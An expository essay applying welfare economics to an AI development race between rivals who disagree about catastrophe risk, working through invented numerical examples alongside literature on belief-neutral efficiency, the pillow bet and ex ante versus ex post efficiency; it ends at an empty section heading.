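# Judging whether an AI race is inefficient when the rivals disagree about catastrophe

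## What inefficiency means when rivals disagree about the risk

In an AI race, two or more developers, whether companies or states, build advanced artificial intelligence as fast as they can in order to be first, and accept a higher risk of catastrophe in doing so. Writers often call such a race inefficient, arguing that all the developers would do better if they slowed down together but that none will slow down alone. That judgement depends on the probability of catastrophe, which one developer may put at one in a hundred and its rival at one in five. Whose probabilities should we then use to judge whether the race is wasteful or too dangerous, and can an outside analyst make that judgement without siding with one of the two?

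*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, gives a strong form of the usual verdict. It claims that universal acceleration is the only stable outcome and that coordinated restraint would be better for every actor, including the eventual winner. It includes the winner for three reasons: nobody can escape an existential catastrophe by coming first, nobody knows beforehand who will come first, and even a decisive lead may not last. But all three can be true while the verdict is false, because a developer who thinks catastrophe very unlikely may still expect to gain from the race. The argument therefore also requires every actor's estimate of the risk to be high enough.

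Stating the problem precisely requires a few terms from game theory and welfare economics. An expected payoff is the average of a choice's possible results, weighted by their probabilities; a one-in-four chance of 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected payoff of 25. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. It is a prediction about what self-interested parties will do, and it isn't necessarily a good outcome. An outcome is Pareto efficient, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no feasible alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. Because this standard doesn't weigh one person's gain against another's loss, it leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. Adding up everybody's payoffs and preferring the larger total ranks every outcome, but it requires comparing gains and losses across people. Economists imagine this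 addition being done by a social planner, an impartial judge who ranks outcomes for everyone together. None of these definitions specifies whose probabilities to use in the averages, which matters when people disagree about the odds.

### Two rivals, two estimates

The following example is invented for illustration, and its numbers and calculations don't come from a published source.

Two rivals, A and B, each choose to go fast or slow. Whoever builds advanced AI first wins a prize worth 100. Going fast lowers a rival's payoff by 2. If either goes fast, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, in which case each loses 200 and there is no prize. If there is no catastrophe, a rival that goes fast alone wins, and if both go fast, each has a 50% chance of winning. If both go slow, there is no catastrophe, but the delay reduces the prize to 80, which they split equally. "Racing" means going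 fast to be first, and "pacing" means that both go slow. A estimates p at 1% and B estimates it at 20%. Each knows the other's estimate but keeps its own.

A rival who races against a fast opponent expects half the prize if there is no catastrophe, loses 2 for certain, and loses another 200 with probability p. The expected payoff is 50(1 − p) − 2 − 200p, or 48 − 250p, which is 45.5 by A's estimate of p and −2 by B's. The other cases are calculated the same way.

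| Situation | Expected payoff | To A (p = 1%) | To B (p = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast against a fast rival | 50(1 − p) − 2 − 200p | 45.5 | −2 |
| Slow against a fast rival | −200p | −2 | −40 |
| Fast against a slow rival | 100(1 − p) − 2 − 200p | 95 | 38 |
| Slow against a slow rival | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A does better by going fast whatever B does. It gets 45.5 rather than −2 if B goes fast, and 95 rather than 40 if B goes slow. B's best choice depends on what A does. If A went slow, B would prefer to go slow too, and get 40 rather than 38. If A goes fast, B prefers to go fast, and get −2 rather than −40. B can see that A will go fast, so it goes fast too, and both going fast is the only equilibrium. B races despite an expected loss because going slow would leave it exposed to the same catastrophe with no chance at the prize.

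Mutual pacing is not an equilibrium here, largely because A is optimistic. If both rivals held B's estimate, mutual pacing would be an equilibrium alongside the race, and they would mainly need reassurance about each other. The temptation to break away from a slow rival disappears once p is above about 19.3%. A's estimate is only 1%, so A is tempted, and no amount of reassurance from B would change that.

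The own-belief Pareto test applies the ordinary standard of efficiency but lets each rival use its own probabilities. An outcome is inefficient if some alternative is better for at least one rival and worse for none. Moving from the race to equal pacing raises B's expected payoff from −2 to 40 but lowers A's from 45.5 to 40. Equal pacing is therefore not a Pareto improvement, and this comparison gives no ground for calling the race inefficient. Nor is the race a Pareto improvement on equal pacing, since B would lose 42. Because A prefers the race to equal pacing, the familiar description of an AI race as a trap that everyone would like to escape is false of A.

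Suppose the rivals could sign a binding agreement to slow down and divide the delayed prize unequally, 46 to A and 34 to B. Both would prefer this to the race by their own estimates, so the race would fail the test. An agreement to slow down together with no side payment is not enough to produce that result. The own-belief verdict therefore depends on which bargains are feasible, and in particular on whether the more frightened rival can compensate the less frightened one for slowing down.

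A judge who applies one probability to both rivals faces no such ambiguity. The race is then worth 48 − 250p to each and equal pacing is worth 40 to each, so pacing is better for both whenever p is above 3.2%. At A's 1%, both gain from racing, but at B's 20%, both gain from pacing. The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. Even at 1%, A would prefer equal pacing if the catastrophe cost each rival more than 750 instead of 200. Someone who thinks of the catastrophe as human extinction may well put the loss far above that, which is probably why the usual verdict seems obvious to many who hold it.

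### Facts and tastes

When people trade because they want different things, economists do not normally ask who is right before calling the trade a good one. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use two examples to explain why different probabilities need special treatment. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice would give two bananas for an apple, and Bob would give two apples for a banana. They swap so that Alice has both apples and Bob has both bananas, and both are better off. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar and disagree about whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two in three, and Bill thinks it is one in three. They bet their dollars, and each expects to gain.

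The algebra of the two cases is the same. In both, one party gives weight 2/3 to the first good and 1/3 to the second, and the other party does the reverse. The goods are apples and bananas in one case, and "dollars if oil is expensive" and "dollars if oil is cheap" in the other. Yet an onlooker has no reason to talk Alice out of liking apples, whereas Ann and Bill cannot both have the right probability. Suppose the weights are one and zero instead. Alice then has no use for bananas, which is a matter of taste. Ann, however, is certain of something that Bill is certain is false, and in a year one of them will turn out to have been wrong. Gilboa and colleagues cite the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that it makes no sense to ask an expert what one's tastes should be, but people sensibly ask experts about probabilities.

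The same exercise works for the race. A different B could accept A's 1% but mind a catastrophe twenty times as much (4,000 instead of 200) and value victory at about 80.8 instead of 100. This B's payoffs in the four situations would still be −2, −40, 38 and 40, so B would act the same way, and the equilibrium and the result of the own-belief test would not change. But because A and B would now agree about the risk, a judge could ask only whose interests should weigh more, not who had misjudged the danger. The judge could not tell the two versions of B apart from behaviour in the race alone.

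For most questions of economic interest, Gilboa and colleagues reject two views of probability that would undermine the distinction. On the first, probabilities are measurable quantities on which all rational people would converge, so lasting disagreement would hardly occur and the problem would seldom arise. On the second, probabilities are only a mathematical device for describing a person's choices, so none could be mistaken and the oil bet would be no more objectionable than the fruit trade. Nobody can calculate the chance of a war next year the way one calculates the chance of heads in three tosses of a coin, yet people argue about such chances, revise them, and criticise one another for unreasonable odds. The chance of an AI catastrophe looks much more like the chance of a war than the chance of heads. A judge therefore has good reason to think that somebody is wrong but no agreed procedure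 for finding out who.

The source of the disagreement also matters. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) distinguishes three possibilities: people process the same evidence badly, they have different evidence, or they started with different priors. Different evidence is a poor explanation here, because A and B know each other's estimates. A well-known group of results shows that rational people with the same prior cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate, since that estimate is itself evidence. So either at least one of A and B reasons badly, for instance from overconfidence, or they started with different priors. Only bad reasoning clearly entitles a judge to override someone, so the paper analyzes cases where the planner is sure that some beliefs are distorted, an assumption that would need its own argument in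 an AI race.

Ann and Bill agree to the oil bet only because their beliefs are incompatible. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In the race, incompatible beliefs instead prevent an agreement. A and B would both agree to slow down equally if they shared B's view.

### Judging beforehand and judging by results

Economists met this problem well before anyone modelled AI. In the late 1960s and 1970s they were extending the theory of efficient markets to an uncertain future by treating the same good delivered in different states of the world as different commodities. Starr (1973), in *Optimal Production and Allocation Under Uncertainty*, pointed out that "efficient" then has two possible meanings. An allocation is efficient ex ante, before the event, if no feasible change would raise anyone's expected utility without lowering someone else's, with each person using their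 own probabilities. Starr called this an Arrow optimum, after Kenneth Arrow, and it is the same idea as the own-belief Pareto test. An allocation is efficient ex post, after the event, if no other feasible allocation would have given someone more actual satisfaction and no one less. Starr, who credited Jacques Drèze with first drawing the distinction, thought ex ante efficiency was not enough: "we are not so much interested in expectations as in results."

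Starr's central result is that when people disagree about probabilities, an allocation that is optimal ex ante may not be optimal ex post. Suppose two farmers trade grain today against claims to grain in the event of a drought. They face the same prices, and each buys claims until the price equals his probability of drought multiplied by the value to him of a little more drought grain relative to grain today. If one farmer thinks drought is twice as likely as the other does, the doubter must end up with a relative value of drought grain twice as high as the believer's. If the drought comes, both would have been better off had the believer traded some of his claims to the doubter for grain today, so the market has misallocated the grain even though it worked perfectly. In Starr's general theorem, an ex ante optimum can be optimal ex post only if the probabilities for the state that occurs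 are "universally similar", which means that some single probability, held by everyone, would leave all of them content with their choices at some prices. If the probabilities are dissimilar enough for every state, there will be misallocation whichever state occurs.

Starr noted, however, that if an allocation is an ex ante optimum, no reallocation made beforehand would make everybody better off in every state. Such a change would also raise everybody's expected utility, so the original allocation could not have been an ex ante optimum.

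Harris (1978), in *Ex-Post Efficiency and Resource Allocation Under Uncertainty*, proposed a way to repair the market without deciding who is right. Each person would be quoted a price for claims on a given state in proportion to the probability that person assigns to it. Someone who expects drought would pay more for drought claims than someone who doubts it, so their beliefs would cancel out. The scheme needs no view about the true odds, but it does require knowing what everyone believes. In an earlier working paper, *Ex Post Efficiency and Resource Allocation Under Uncertainty* (1976), Harris noted that once production is included, ex post efficiency is inadequate for ranking allocations. This limitation is serious for a race, where the choice is mainly about what gets built and how dangerously, and only secondarily about who holds which claims.

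In the running example, if the race ends without catastrophe, the winner gets 98 and the loser −2, whereas pacing would have given them 40 each. Neither option is better for both rivals, but the race has the higher total, 96 against 80. If the race ends in catastrophe, each gets −202, and pacing would have been better for both. The comparison therefore depends on whether catastrophe occurs, and anyone judging the race in advance needs a probability to weigh the two cases against each other.

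The ex post criterion, as economists now use the phrase, can be applied before the outcome is known. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, define it as respecting what people unanimously want within each state, while the social observer weighs the states by the observer's own probabilities. The ex ante criterion respects what people unanimously want before the event, given their own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato report the classic objection that the ex ante criterion extends people's authority from their values to their factual judgements. An observer can only accept people's utilities, because they are neither correct nor incorrect, but an observer with evidence can dispute a probability.

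In *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*, Peter Hammond summarises the conclusion of his 1981 article on the two criteria. If society's probability assessments differ from those of individuals, social welfare will not follow individuals' own preferences for trade in claims on uncertain events, and markets in such claims cannot bring about a full ex post optimum. Hammond favoured the ex post criterion. In a later conversation that Mongin (2019) published as *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, he added that an ex post judge can still use individuals' beliefs by combining their probabilities directly, instead of taking them as already incorporated in each person's expected utility.

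One might hope to satisfy both criteria at once. Mongin and Pivato explain why that fails. Suppose there are two states and the observer's valuation of every prospect is a weighted sum of A's and B's expected utilities, as respect for unanimity requires. With q for probabilities, V for the rivals' utilities, Z for the observer's, and positive weights a and b, the equation reads:

q(1)·Z(1) + q(2)·Z(2) = a·[qA(1)·VA(1) + qA(2)·VA(2)] + b·[qB(1)·VB(1) + qB(2)·VB(2)]

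The right side has four terms and the left side has two, and the two sides must be equal for every possible prospect. The four terms reduce to two if A and B have the same probabilities or the same utilities. Otherwise one of the weights must be zero, which means the observer ignores either A or B. A and B differ in both probabilities and utilities, because they disagree about p and each wants the prize for themselves.

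In a later paper, *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (2019), Mongin and Pivato still called the conflict old and unresolved, and noted that Starr and Hammond had considered only the two extreme solutions, each of which keeps one criterion and rejects the other. The conflict disappears when everyone's probabilities are identical, at least under the simple preferences that Starr assumed. *Discrepancies between ex ante and ex post efficiency under identical subjective probabilities* makes this qualification explicit. Relaxing the assumptions about rationality has not removed the conflict. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new impossibility for a more general class of preferences, and concludes that it remains difficult to respect unanimity without ignoring some individuals, even for a social preference that treats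 individual beliefs flexibly.

### The judge's choice of probability

Brunnermeier and colleagues state the practical problem as "Which belief should the planner use?" A judge who adds up payoffs and uses one probability of catastrophe, p, for both rivals values the race at 96 − 500p in total and pacing at 80.

A judge who adopts A's estimate values the race at 91 and lets it run, while one who adopts B's values it at −4 and would stop it. Either way, the judge has taken one rival's side. Averaging the two estimates gives a risk of 10.5%, which makes the race worth 43.5, well below the 80 from pacing, so a judge who averages would favor pacing. But averaging has its own problems, and there is no particular reason to think the midpoint is true.

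A more cautious judge may consider the whole range from 1% to 20% instead of picking one number, and accept only verdicts that hold throughout it. This is the idea behind the belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues. It gives no verdict between the race and equal pacing, because their ranking changes at 3.2%, which is inside the range. Gilboa and colleagues instead require that all parties favor a change under their own beliefs, and that there be some single belief under which they would all still favor it. A move from the race to equal pacing fails the first requirement because A does not want it.

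The judge may also use outside evidence. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow a planner with independent knowledge to widen the set of reasonable beliefs, or to exclude beliefs that somebody holds. In the example, the judge would need only good grounds for placing p above or below 3.2%, not a precise figure, but A's and B's own estimates fall on opposite sides of 3.2%.

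## The pillow bet and the belief-neutral test

A judge who accepts only verdicts that hold across a range of estimates needs cases where every estimate in the range gives the same ranking. Brunnermeier and colleagues build their criterion on one such case, a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, over what was inside a pillow. Joe thought the probability that the filling was natural down was 0.9. Bob thought it was 0.1 and that polyester was more likely. They agreed that Bob would pay Joe $100 if the filling was natural and Joe would pay Bob $100 if it was artificial. They could only find out by cutting the pillow open, which would ruin it, so the winner would buy a new one for $50.

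Each man thinks he has a 0.9 chance of winning, which would leave him $50 ahead after he has replaced the pillow, and a 0.1 chance of losing $100. His expected gain is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100, or $35. Both want the bet, and by the own-belief Pareto test it is an improvement on not betting. But the $100 only moves from one man to the other, and the pillow is gone whoever wins. Together they will be $50 poorer. Calculating both men's prospects from the same probability makes this visible:

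| Probability of natural down | Joe's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (Joe's) | $35 | −$85 | −$50 |
| 0.5 | −$25 | −$25 | −$50 |
| 0.1 (Bob's) | −$85 | $35 | −$50 |

The two $35 gains that make the bet attractive come from different rows. Joe gains only if the probability of natural down is above two thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one third, so no single probability makes the bet good for both.

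The details of the bet can change without affecting the result. In Brunnermeier and colleagues' 2012 slides, the two men share the cost of the new pillow, which raises each one's expected gain to $55 and leaves the joint loss at $50. The loss doesn't have to be the same under every belief either. If an artificial pillow cost only $20 to replace, the expected joint loss would be $47 by Joe's probability and $23 by Bob's. The two men would still lose money jointly whichever of them was right about the filling, though the amount would differ.

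### Two versions of the criterion

By default, the set of reasonable beliefs contains every weighted average of the parties' probabilities. For the pillow, that means every probability from 0.1 to 0.9 that it contains natural down. According to the slides, this default assumes that the truth lies somewhere between the parties' beliefs. Where the parties agree on some statistic, reasonable beliefs must also match it. For example, drivers may agree on the overall accident rate even though each expects the accidents to happen to others.

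Later work uses similar restrictions. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) also makes society's probabilities weighted averages of individual ones, so society adopts any probability that everyone shares and adds no uncertainty beyond their disagreement. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Billot and Qu, 2021) counts unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable.

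The first version of the criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues uses a welfare function. The judge decides how much each party's interests count, picks a reasonable belief, calculates everyone's expected utility with it, and adds up the results:

W(x) = a·E[uA(x)] + b·E[uB(x)]

Here x is an option, uA and uB are the parties' utilities, a and b are their weights, and E is the average under the chosen belief. Option x is belief-neutral superior to option y if W(x) is at least as high as W(y) under every reasonable belief and strictly higher under at least one. If Joe and Bob care only about their expected wealth and the judge weights them equally, not betting is $50 better than betting under every belief.

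Unequal weights can remove this result. If the judge counts Joe's dollars more than about 2.4 times as heavily as Bob's, Joe's expected gain of $35 outweighs Bob's expected loss of $85 under Joe's probability. The bet still looks bad under Bob's probability, so the judge can't rank the two options.

The second version uses Pareto dominance instead of weights. An outcome is belief-neutral Pareto inefficient if, for every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, with everyone's utility calculated by that same belief. The alternative may differ from one belief to the next. If Bob paid Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone, both would be better off by Joe's probability. Joe would have $80 instead of an expected $35, and Bob would lose $80 instead of an expected $85. By Bob's probability, both would be better off if Joe paid Bob $80.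 For every probability in between, some payment would leave both better off than the bet does, so the bet is inefficient whatever weights the judge might have chosen.

An outcome is belief-neutral Pareto efficient if, under every reasonable belief, no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Not betting is efficient in this sense because the only possible change is a transfer of money, which always leaves someone worse off. Many outcomes are neither efficient nor inefficient by this test, because they can be improved on under some reasonable beliefs but not under others.

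Because the alternative can vary with the belief, a judge using the Pareto version can identify a bad outcome without knowing what should replace it. The judge could not recommend the $80 payment without deciding who was right about the pillow. Brunnermeier and colleagues answer that there is often a belief-neutral efficient outcome the judge can recommend, which in this case is not betting. No-betting Pareto dominance does not rank the two options, because both men want to bet.

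### Harm by whose belief

An externality is normally a harm that someone's choice imposes on other people. That meaning doesn't cover Bob, who agreed to the bet and is better off by his own probability. Brunnermeier and colleagues widen it by measuring harm with the belief of the person who causes it instead of the person exposed to it. By Joe's probability, Joe gains $35 on average and Bob loses $85. By Bob's probability, the amounts are reversed. Even a libertarian who would let people do anything that doesn't hurt others then has a reason to object, since each man's belief implies that he gains less than the other loses.

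The three authors disagree about this. In a footnote, they report that one of them rejects the broadened use of the word, and they suggest that a new term could describe gaining at others' expense under one's own beliefs but not under theirs. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, reach a similar moral position without the word. They imagine Ann, who is about to bet against Bill on the stock market, asking her father for advice. He tells her that if her beliefs are right, Bill is making a mistake, and she should warn him instead of taking advantage of it. The father's standard is stricter than the law or ordinary commercial practice, and one can admire it without wanting a regulator to enforce it.

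The harm in an AI race fits the ordinary definition. Suppose A and B start at the same pace, and A then goes fast while B stays slow. By A's estimate of the risk, A gains 55 and B loses 42. By B's estimate, A loses 2 and B loses 80. B is worse off by both estimates and did not consent. Unlike in the pillow bet, the total is positive by A's own belief, because A gains more than B loses. Measuring harm by the belief of whoever causes it would also put the damage to B at 42 instead of 80. A more optimistic developer would then count as doing less harm, which seems a poor rule for a dangerous technology.

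### Whether somebody has to be mistaken

The belief-neutral criterion disregards what Joe and Bob each want given their own beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this is paternalistic and defend it on the premise that the judge is sure some beliefs are distorted. For the pillow bet, they suggest asking the two men why they bet. If they bet for fun, the fun may have been worth a pillow. If each bet because he expected to win, at least one was overconfident, though it may be hard to tell which.

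To identify distorted beliefs in financial trades, they suggest using psychological evidence or ruling out other explanations. For example, people invest heavily in their employers and in companies close to their profession, and they tend to lose money on these investments. The motive can't be to spread risk, because that would require investing in the opposite direction. Superior information would produce gains on average, so distorted beliefs are the remaining explanation.

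The argument about investors relies on many investments with known results, but a judge of an AI race has no comparable record of AI catastrophes against which to check estimates of 1% or 20%. Asking A why it races would show only that it wants the prize and thinks the risk is small. General evidence that people are overconfident might make a judge suspicious of A's estimate, but it wouldn't show that this particular estimate was distorted. People can also exaggerate dangers.

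The judge also cannot infer from the disagreement alone that someone is overconfident, because the rivals may have started from different priors. Brunnermeier and colleagues leave this case out of their analysis, though they report that economists tend to think priors depend on a person's background and experience.

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, attacks the case for intervention at this point by asking why society should stop two investors from trading when neither is irrational, both know that only their beliefs differ, and nobody else is harmed. Economists usually see both sides' expectation of gain as a compelling reason to allow a trade. Duffie finds that reason more persuasive than any principle for forbidding it, and he regards probabilities, like utilities, as matters of personal taste.

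The pillow bet costs Joe and Bob $50 between them whether they reason badly or have different priors. Whether their beliefs are distorted matters when the judge goes from observing that loss to overruling two people who have accepted it. Gayer and colleagues argue that even among perfectly rational people, the usual case for a trade is weaker when the parties trade only because their beliefs contradict each other. That seems a good reason to hesitate, but a weaker reason for a ban than evidence of an error would be.

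Duffie's defence of the bettors does not apply to the race. He expressly sets aside harm to third parties, and an AI catastrophe could harm people who had no part in the decision. B also doesn't consent in the sense he has in mind, since it would prefer equal pacing and goes fast only because A does.

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, object on grounds of consistency. They imagine a regulator who approves or bans trades that all the participants want, and they propose three requirements:

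- The regulator should allow any trade among people who share the same beliefs.
- If the regulator allows several unrelated trades of that kind separately, it should also allow them when they arrive as one package.
- If the regulator allows a package of two unrelated trades, it should allow either one alone.

Crès and Tvede prove that the only policy meeting all three requirements is to ban nothing. To see why, we can add two people who want insurance to the example of Ann and Bill's bet on the price of oil. Cai shares Ann's beliefs, and Djal shares Bill's. The regulator must allow Ann to insure Cai and Bill to insure Djal, both separately and as a package. But the package leaves everyone with the same holdings as if Ann had bet with Bill and Cai had exchanged risks with Djal. The regulator must then allow the bet alone, by the third requirement. According to Crès and Tvede, the belief-neutral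 criterion violates two of the requirements on one interpretation and all three on another.

Their proof regroups trades that affect only the people who make them. The objection is therefore serious for a regulator of financial bets but weak for an AI race, where nobody can separate one rival's exposure to catastrophe from the other's decision to go fast.

### The poisonous pillow

Brunnermeier and colleagues also describe a version of the bet for which their criterion gives no verdict. Joe's belief is as before, but Bob now thinks, with probability 0.9, that the pillow contains something poisonous. If he is right, cutting it open removes a danger to the public. They value this benefit at $100, assign it to Bob, and drop the cost of a new pillow. If Joe is right, the bet destroys a good pillow and the replacement costs $50. The loser still pays the winner $100, which makes no difference to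 the total. With r for the probability of poison, the expected total is:

100r − 50(1 − r) = 150r − 50

The bet has an expected total loss of $35 at Joe's probability of poison, 0.1, and an expected total gain of $85 at Bob's, 0.9. The paper gives only the signs of these totals, but its numbers imply that the total is zero when 150r equals 50, at a probability of one third. A judge who thinks poison less likely than that should want the pillow left alone, and one who thinks it more likely should want it opened. Joe and Bob both want the bet, so they have no practical dispute for the judge to settle. But the judge can't say whether their agreement is good without estimating how likely poison is.

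Under the paper's instructions for such cases, the judge should choose a belief-neutral efficient outcome if one exists, avoid any belief-neutral inefficient outcome, and otherwise not intervene in the market. The third instruction doesn't follow from neutrality about beliefs, because being unable to rank two options isn't a reason to prefer the one that will happen anyway. A judge who followed it would let Joe and Bob make their bet about the pillow. Going fast is the equilibrium in an AI race, so the judge would also let the rivals race, which A wants and B does not.

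### The test applied to the race

The race resembles the poisonous pillow because its total value depends on a disputed probability, here the probability p of catastrophe. Adding the two payoffs removes the question of who wins, since the prize is worth 100 to either rival. Racing totals 96 − 500p and pacing totals 80, so racing has the higher total only if p is below 3.2%. The 96 is the prize of 100 minus the 4 that the two rivals together spend on going fast. The 500 is the prize of 100 that nobody collects after a catastrophe plus the loss of 200 to each rival.

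The total for racing falls in a straight line as p rises, and the total for pacing stays at 80, so the two lines cross only once. The judge therefore needs to check only the lowest and highest estimates of p. If pacing has the higher total at both, it also has the higher total at every estimate in between. This shortcut would be unsafe if the ranking could change twice, for instance if racing were better only at middling levels of risk.

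A's 1% and B's 20% are on opposite sides of 3.2%, so the criterion doesn't settle whether the race is inefficient. If A's estimate were 5%, racing would total 71 by A's estimate and −4 by B's, and the race would fail the test under every reasonable belief. A would then expect 35.5 from racing and 40 from equal pacing, so it would prefer that both slow down. It would still go fast, because going fast would remain its better choice whatever B did. The usual description of the race as a trap that neither rival wants to be in would then be correct.

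By the belief-neutral test, the race in this example is inefficient compared with equal pacing only when both rivals already prefer equal pacing by their own estimates, because under any one value of p each rival expects half of the total. Adding up the payoffs cancels the disagreement in the pillow bet, where each man expects to win at the other's expense, but not in the race, where A and B disagree about a danger that threatens them both.

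Brunnermeier and colleagues help to explain the limitation in their 2012 slides, where they write that the criterion does not apply to one person's irrational behaviour against nature, because nature is not part of social welfare. Bob collects the money if Joe is wrong about the pillow, but nobody receives what A loses if A is wrong about the risk of catastrophe. The judge therefore can't subtract one party's gain from another's loss to find a total free of the disputed probability.

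A race can also pass the test when it is far too dangerous. If A estimated the risk at 1% and B at 3%, racing would total 91 by A's estimate and 81 by B's, and it would be belief-neutral superior to pacing even if the true risk were 20%. Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can miss losses from a mistake that everyone shares. This is a particular concern if the people who build AI tend to be those who worry about it least.

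A and B also might not have exact numbers, but the criterion gives each party a single set of probabilities and leaves out any aversion to not knowing the odds. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies collective choices among people who each find several probabilities plausible, and mentions climate change as an example. If A thought anything from 1% to 6% plausible, and the judge treated that whole range as reasonable, there would still be no verdict between racing and pacing. A's range would allow a verdict only if every figure in it were on the same side of 3.2% as B's.

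### Waste and danger

The verdict changes if the rivals have a third option. Suppose the 2 that each spends on going fast pays for things it needs only because of the other, such as repeating the other's research and keeping its own secret. A joint project could then go just as fast, with the same risk p, and save all 4. If the rivals shared its results equally, each would expect 50 − 250p instead of 48 − 250p. The totals for the three options are as follows:

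| Option | Expected total | At A's 1% | At B's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 96 − 500p | 91 | −4 |
| Joint fast project | 100 − 500p | 95 | 0 |
| Pacing | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The joint project beats the race by 4 under every belief, so the race is now belief-neutral inefficient. The race also fails the own-belief Pareto test, because A expects 47.5 from the joint project instead of 45.5, and B expects 0 instead of −2. The judge can therefore call the race inefficient without claiming that anyone's belief is distorted or overruling anyone. If the joint project still had to spend 2 to go fast, it would beat the race by only 2, but still under every belief.

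The joint project beats pacing only when p is below 4%, and the two rivals' estimates are on opposite sides of that figure too, so no option is best under every reasonable belief. A judge who follows the criterion would rule out the race but have no basis for choosing between going fast together and slowing down together.

The total loss from racing instead of pacing, which is 80 − (96 − 500p), can be divided into two parts:

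4 + (500p − 20)

The 4 is duplicated cost, which is wasted whatever the risk is. The part in brackets is the expected loss from catastrophe minus the 20 that the rivals gain by not delaying the prize. It measures excessive danger, and its sign depends on p. It is −15 by A's estimate, which means the danger is worth accepting, and 80 by B's. An outside analyst can therefore call the race wasteful without taking a side, but needs a view on p to call it too dangerous. In this example, the disputed part is, by B's estimate, twenty times as large as the 4 that everyone can agree on.

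The separation is also less tidy if merging the projects affects safety. Two independent teams might catch each other's mistakes, for example. Suppose the joint project therefore raises the probability of catastrophe by a fifth. Its total is then 100 − 600p, which beats the race only when p is below 4%. Pacing beats the race when p is above 3.2%. At least one of the two is better than racing under every reasonable belief, so the race is still belief-neutral Pareto inefficient. But neither is better across the whole range from 1% to 20%, so the judge would know that the race was a mistake without being able to tell the rivals what to do instead.

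### What equal weights assume

Adding A's payoff to B's with equal weights counts a gain to one as much as the same gain to the other. That is fairly easy to accept when two economists have $100 at stake. In the symmetrical race, the choice of weights doesn't affect the comparison with equal pacing. Both rivals do equally well under each option for any given p, so every set of weights gives the same threshold of 3.2%.

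Once one rival is ahead, two judges who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about the race because they weight the rivals' interests differently. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning if both go fast and there is no catastrophe. A's expected payoff from racing is then 78 − 280p and B's is 18 − 220p. The total is still 96 − 500p, so a judge with equal weights still prefers pacing above 3.2%. A judge who counts A's interests three times as heavily as B's would prefer pacing only above about 8.7%. One who counts B's interests three times as heavily as A's would prefer pacing even if p were zero, because pacing divides the prize more equally.

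The Pareto version avoids these weights but requires compensation. If the agreed risk were 5%, A would expect 64 from a race it was leading, and B would expect 7. Equal pacing would give A only 40, so both would gain from slowing down only if A received more than 64 of the 80. Joe and Bob could settle such a difference with a cheque, but rival powers would need a binding agreement to divide the benefits of a technology that neither has built.

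Each rival power may also believe that its own victory would be good for the world and the other's bad. A judge who accepted either view would have to value the prize differently depending on who won, so beliefs about who would win would no longer cancel out of the total.

The sum also includes only the two rivals. If everyone else would lose more than 1,100 in total from a catastrophe, and would gain nothing from having advanced AI sooner, pacing would be better even at A's estimate of 1%. Any benefit to them from faster development would raise the threshold again. The judge would have to decide how much to count these losses and benefits, and whether the set of reasonable beliefs should include those of people outside the race.

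## The duel both sides want and the averaged probability

A and B can't agree to slow down because they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Rivals may also disagree about who will win, and that can lead them to agree to race. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this kind of agreement with a duel. Two gentlemen arrange to fight at dawn, though either may still back out. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who gives himself a probability w of winning therefore values the duel at:

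w − 5(1 − w) = 6w − 5

This is positive if w is above five sixths, or about 83.3%. Each man puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both want to fight. At 85%, each expects to gain 0.1. But one man will win and the other will die, so their actual payoffs will add up to −4 whoever wins.

The two men want opposite results, but each expects the one he wants, so both prefer fighting to staying at home. Fighting is therefore an improvement by the own-belief Pareto test. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society shouldn't treat the men's agreement as a reason for the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

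A race can have the same structure. In the following variant of the running example, which is also invented, A and B both put p at 5%, but each gives itself a 70% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Each then values the race at:

100 × 0.7 × 0.95 − 2 − 200 × 0.05 = 54.5

Both rivals want to race because each values the race at more than the 40 it would get from equal pacing. Their valuations of the race add up to 109. If the risk is 5%, the race is worth only 71 in total, whichever rival is right about who would win, while pacing is worth 80. The other 38 comes from counting part of the prize twice, since each rival gives itself a 70% chance of winning and those chances add up to 140%.

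At the agreed risk of 5%, no single probability of A winning would make both rivals prefer the race. If q is that probability, A values the race at 95q − 12 and B values it at 95(1 − q) − 12. A therefore prefers it to the 40 from pacing only if q is above 54.7%, and B only if q is below 45.3%. This makes the race belief-neutral inefficient. No-betting Pareto dominance, however, allows any single belief, even one that contradicts an estimate the rivals share. If both put the risk at 2% and each rival's chance of winning at 50%, each would value the race at 43, so the race does no-betting Pareto dominate pacing. The race also passes the own-belief test, even if the rivals can compensate each other, because no division of the 80 from pacing gives each of them the 54.5 they expect from the race.

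Each duellist had to be more than 83.3% confident of winning to want the duel, but a developer needs only more than 54.7% confidence to want this race. Two developers who each thought they were slightly ahead would both choose it.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

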